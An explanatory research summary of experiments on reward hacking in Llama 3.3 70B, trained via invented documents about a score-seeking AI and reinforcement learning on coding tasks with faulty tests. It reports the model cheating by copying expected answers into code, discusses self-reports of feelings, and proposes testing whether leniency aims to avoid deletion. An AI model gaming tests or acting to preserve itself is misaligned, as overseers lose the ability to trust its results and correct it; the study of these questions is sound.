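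*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4, which wants a score of 1 on each task and is content once it gets that score. They then told the model that it was PRISM-4 and trained it on 200 examples in which it cheated because its score wasn't guaranteed. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems that each included one faulty test. Correct programs failed this test, so the model could earn reward only by cheating, for example by copying the expected answers into its code.

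After this training, the researchers gave the model new problems and told it that its score would be 1 whatever it did. It cheated about 10% of the time. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time despite the guarantee.

They compared this with a simpler method, which was to tell the model to cheat during training and then leave out the instruction afterwards. With a general instruction to cheat, the model still cheated about 50% of the time. With an instruction describing the exact trick, it cheated about 0% of the time, but developers who knew the trick in advance could usually block it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models given these instructions had none of the preparatory training.

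The guarantee removes the benefit of cheating, so the drop to 10% looks like evidence that the model was pursuing a score. Readers commenting on *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* suggested another explanation. Whenever training rewarded the model for cheating, it had read that its score wasn't guaranteed, so it may have learned to cheat only when it saw those words. The readers proposed changing just a few words of the prompt, and repeating the experiment without the invented documents to see whether the documents had any effect.

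The researchers' observations also suggest that the model wasn't simply pursuing a score. Without the guarantee, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. This looks more like a trained habit, since the 200 examples had only shown it cheating in that situation. The 10% figure is a rough estimate because the test set contained only ten problems.

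### Why the model wants approval, and whether it matters to the model

Even a perfect set of results would not reveal a welfare interest, because a three-line program could produce the ratings in the invented example.

Asking the model doesn't help much either, because training can change its answers. Before training, Zhong's Qwen model always answered no when asked whether it had feelings, was conscious or was suffering. After training on rewards the model had chosen for itself, many copies claimed to have feelings or be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering. Some of these copies answered yes to almost any question, so Zhong also analyzed the results without them.

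The tests also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to stay in use, because its leniency would fade in both cases once its ratings stopped counting. Testers could try to separate the two motives by teaching a copy of the model that approval still brings a high score but that developers will delete the copy afterwards whatever it scores. If the copy stopped being lenient, it was probably using approval to stay in use. If it remained lenient, it might want approval for its own sake, but it might also doubt that it will be deleted or want approval for a reason the testers hadn't considered.

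Longer training tasks could make this problem worse. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen doubted that today's incidents come from models with hidden long-term plans. But he warned that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that was only gaming a test.
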